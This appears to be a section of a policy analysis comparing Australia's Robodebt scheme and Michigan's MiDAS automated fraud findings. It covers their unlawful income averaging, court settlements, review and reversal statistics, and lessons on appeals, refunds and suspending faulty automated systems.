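Court action stopped the averaging. In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, announced a challenge in the Federal Court. That November the government agreed to court orders declaring that the averaged debt in the case was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts without evidence such as payslips.

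In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The commission also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who oversaw the scheme's introduction and later became prime minister, had misled the cabinet. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct but found that two former senior officials had engaged in it. An earlier disciplinary inquiry had ended in fines and demotions but no dismissals.

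### Refunds and compensation in Australia

In May 2020 the government promised to repay 470,000 debts in full. By the end of July it had returned A$224 million to more than 145,000 people. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement worth A$1.87 billion. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and A$112 million was compensation, an average of about A$280 for each of 400,000 people.

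TRT World says Robodebt "recovered" A$1.76 billion, but the settlement refunded only A$751 million. The larger figure is probably the total the government had claimed, since adding the A$112 million in compensation to it gives the value of the settlement.

The royal commission then uncovered evidence that had not been available for the first settlement, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. On June 23, 2026, a judge approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each.

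SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That seems to include roughly A$1 billion in cancelled debts, so the cash cost of refunds, compensation and fees is closer to A$1.4 billion. In its 2015 budget, the government had expected the scheme to bring in A$1.5 billion.

Some matters were still open after the judge's approval. By August, the class action's financial backer had gone to an appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September, the government was preparing a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without the income test exemption, compensation for a past unlawful debt could reduce the benefit someone receives now.

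### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency also used a rule-based system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS could accuse people of fraud, find them guilty and start collecting penalties without staff involvement. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against two contractors, describes the process.

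1. MiDAS flagged differences between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed.
2. It sent each person a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If nobody replied in time, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
4. It demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount.
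5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it arranged to intercept their tax refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages.

Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing. It treated people who did not respond as guilty of fraud, although many had stopped claiming benefits by then and had no reason to check their online accounts. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her account almost a year after her benefits ended. MiDAS billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

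MiDAS also averaged income. The agency's notice in Khadija Cole's case showed wages of $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. As a result, the agency billed her for $4,706 in benefits and an $18,824 penalty. A consulting company, CSG, had recommended spreading earnings this way when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. CSG had also recommended that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions, but the agency let the software decide cases by itself.

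### Re-examining the fraud findings

The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In 2016 it re-examined a first batch of 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported the same percentage for decisions made by the computer. The agency then reviewed the rest, and the final results are in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) and SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

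| Fraud findings that nobody appealed | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The often-quoted 93% therefore applies only to the first batch. If that whole batch belongs in the first row, the agency reversed about 74% of the other computer-only findings.

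A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that most people whose decisions were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency has an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, because an honest mistake on a form can lead to an overpayment. Even if it is true, the penalty would have no basis.

Even when staff were involved, 44% of the findings were wrong. One reason is that staff could use the same decision rules as the software. Part-way through the review, the agency traced 72% of the reversals in this group to averaging wages over three months, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had since disallowed the practice.

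### Collection, refunds and the settlements

The agency kept collecting on the automatic findings after it stopped making them. It agreed to stop collecting only 17 months later, on January 11, 2017, under a federal judge's order that FOX 17's *UIA agrees to halt unemployment ‘fraud’ collections* (2017) describes. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency took another $605.84 from the wages of Jason Doss, a Ford worker, in the weeks after the order. It had already taken a quarter of his pay for nearly two years, and the total exceeded $14,000.

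A settlement in February 2017 required the agency to stop collections and review its fraud findings. The agency also had to report on its progress and on new fraud findings for two years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Reports on new findings are useful after a repair because they let outsiders check whether the old pattern has returned. Michigan later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

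In August 2017 the agency announced refunds of $20.8 million. Democrats in the state legislature objected that the refunds would not make up for the missed rent and car payments, foreclosures and bankruptcies that the false accusations had caused, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*. Compensation for these losses depended on a second lawsuit, which began in 2015 and ended with a $20 million settlement in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the settlement, an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). By comparison, the agency had re-examined the cases of almost 50,000 people.

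The group was small partly because a 2019 court decision reduced the number of eligible people, as the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) acknowledges. People also had to register by a deadline. An agency that knows whom it wrongly accused shouldn't make them apply for refunds, although it may need to ask about losses its records don't show, such as a foreclosure.

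In 2023 a federal appeals court also ruled for the agency's supervisors, finding that the procedures had not violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The case shows that an agency cannot rely much on the threat of personal lawsuits to make officials act on a warning.

### What appeals and complaints can show

Only 4,955 of about 67,700 Michigan fraud findings, or 7%, went through an appeal. A later re-examination reversed almost 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. An agency that counted only successful appeals would have estimated its error rate at 7% or less.

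The success rate of appeals can overstate a system's error rate. Appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That implies an error rate of 92%, compared with the 70% the agency found in cases that weren't appealed. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. Judges also hear evidence the agency never had, so a reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable given what the agency knew.

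Many people didn't appeal because they didn't know about the decision. MiDAS sent two different notices with the same title and form number, and neither explained why the agency thought the person had acted intentionally. Some notices went to old addresses. Michelle Davison testified that she learned of the finding against her when the government intercepted her tax refund.

People who gain from a mistake have even less reason to report it. The pension software overpaid some Australians for up to 12 years, and few of them would have had reason to complain even if they had noticed. According to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023), Michigan overpaid more than $6 billion after March 2020 on claims that it should have flagged as potentially fraudulent. Claimants who had committed fraud would not have appealed against those payments.

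Appeals and complaints are still a useful early warning. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes a graph of Michigan's backlog of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The backlog had begun to grow before MiDAS launched, so the total alone could not show how much the software had contributed. Sorting the appeals by the reason for the original decision would have been more informative. If, for example, 400 people object to fraud findings in a month and 300 of them never answered a questionnaire, a reviewer knows to start with the rule on unanswered questionnaires.

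Agencies also need a rule for cases they lose. When a tribunal rejects the method behind a decision, and not just the agency's factual findings in that case, the agency should have perhaps 60 days either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. It should suspend the method while it decides. This rule would have forced the Australian government to defend income averaging in a higher court or give it up after the 2017 tribunal rulings, about two years before it stopped using the method.

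### The two timetables compared

The time from first warning to halt depends on what counts as a warning. In this table, the first warning in each case is a public or measurable sign.

| | Robodebt | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions begin | July 2016, after pilots | October 2013 |
| Warning | Ombudsman's report, April 2017 | Peak in the appeals backlog, April 2015 |
| Halt | Averaging ends, November 2019 | Automatic fraud findings end, August 2015 |
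| Warning to halt | 31 months | 4 months |
| Large-scale refunds | Under way by July 2020 | Announced August 2017 |
| Halt to refunds | 8 months | 24 months |
| Latest compensation approved | June 2026 | January 2024 |
| Halt to latest compensation | 79 months | 101 months |

Both governments would look slower if the delay were counted from an earlier date. Australian officials had legal advice against the scheme before it began, and counting from then would put the delay at more than four years. In Michigan, the appeals backlog was growing long before it peaked. The judge in the contractors' case wrote that the state auditor published a report on the system in June 2015, but the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) is dated February 2016. Unless the judge meant a different audit, the auditor's findings came out six months after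 the switch-off.

Australia repaid people sooner than Michigan did, even though Michigan stopped its system sooner. One likely reason is that Australia conceded that averaging was an unlawful basis for a debt, so it could refund everyone whose debt was based on averaging without working out what each person owed. Michigan re-examined its cases individually. Assuming one hour per case, reviewing 62,784 cases would take about 37 people a full year.

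Refunding everyone is quicker than deciding each case individually, but some people may keep money they owed. That seems acceptable when the agency used an unlawful method for the whole group. Individual decisions make more sense when the method was lawful and the software misapplied it to only some people. Even then, the agency can freeze all the debts on the first day, cancel every penalty that lacks evidence of intent, and use its staff time for the remaining cases.

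### Reclaiming money after an official mistake

Correcting a fault may also show that the agency paid some people too much. Public money is limited, and people who received the right amount may resent others keeping more. Some laws also require agencies to recover overpayments. But a person who reported everything correctly had no reason to doubt the payment and has probably spent it. Recovering it from someone on a low income makes them pay for the agency's mistake, often years later.

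Bridge Michigan (2021) reported that up to 648,000 people might have to repay unemployment benefits after the state changed its rules. By October 2022, the state said it had waived more than 62,000 overpayments. Waivers can save an agency money. For example, if the average debt is $750 and the agency expects to recover half of what it claims, it would collect an average of $375 per debt but spend $400 recalculating the debt and handling objections.

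A reasonable policy is to reclaim money when the person gave false information or clearly should have noticed the error, and to waive the debt otherwise. Someone who normally gets $300 a week and receives $30,000 should ask about it. A pensioner whose payment is $10 too high because of a hidden rule can't be expected to notice. The agency should never add a penalty or interest to a debt it caused. It should also repay everyone it underpaid, without making them apply.

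Agencies should wait until any appeal is over before collecting a debt. In 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency said it would keep to this practice for fraud findings (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). That promise did not cover other debts, and during the pandemic the agency ordered people to repay benefits before it could determine whether they had protested or appealed in time. It agreed to a $55 million settlement (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement*, 2024). A court approved the final settlement and ended a pause on collection in May 2025 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit*, 2025).

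### When the manual process is slow or wrong too

Suspending a faulty system can hurt people if staff cannot keep up. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims a week and refuses 300, including 60 that it should have granted. Staff can decide 400 claims a week, and they wrongly refuse 4% of them. The agency expects the repair to take eight weeks.

| Option | Wrong refusals in eight weeks | Claims still waiting |
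|---|---|---|
| Keep the system running | 480 | 0 |
| Switch it off and use only staff | 128 | 4,800 |
| Let it grant claims, and send every proposed refusal to staff | Far fewer than 480 if staff review carefully | 0 |

The third option is the best if the system's grants are reliable. Staff have time to review 300 proposed refusals a week, and the other 700 people get their money without delay. If the grants may also be wrong, the agency could decide who will bear the cost of any overpayments, then make provisional payments and check them later.

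Systems that collect debts or impose penalties are different, because a person loses nothing when the agency delays a bill. By September 2019 Robodebt had brought in A$785 million, or roughly A$20 million a month since its launch. A six-month pause after the ombudsman's report would have delayed about A$120 million, and the government could still have collected any genuine debts. The government later paid more than four times that amount in the second settlement alone. When there is serious doubt that such a system is lawful, the agency should suspend it at once and then investigate.

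Fraud checks on new payments are harder to suspend, because the agency may never recover money it pays to a criminal. Michigan's pandemic overpayments show how large the losses can be, though a sudden surge in claims explains at least part of the overpayments. They do not show that ending automatic fraud findings in 2015 was a mistake. Holding payments for investigation can also harm honest claimants. In December 2022, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but any honest claimants were waiting for money to live on.

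An agency in this position can keep using the software to flag claims but stop letting it decide them. Staff would check flagged claims, starting with the claimants in greatest hardship, and release the money if they had not found evidence of fraud by a fixed deadline. The official who orders the change should also write down what would justify restoring automatic decisions, such as a blind re-decision of 300 cases that finds no recurrence of the fault. Without such a condition, officials may restore automatic decisions because the backlog is growing, whether or not the fault has been fixed.
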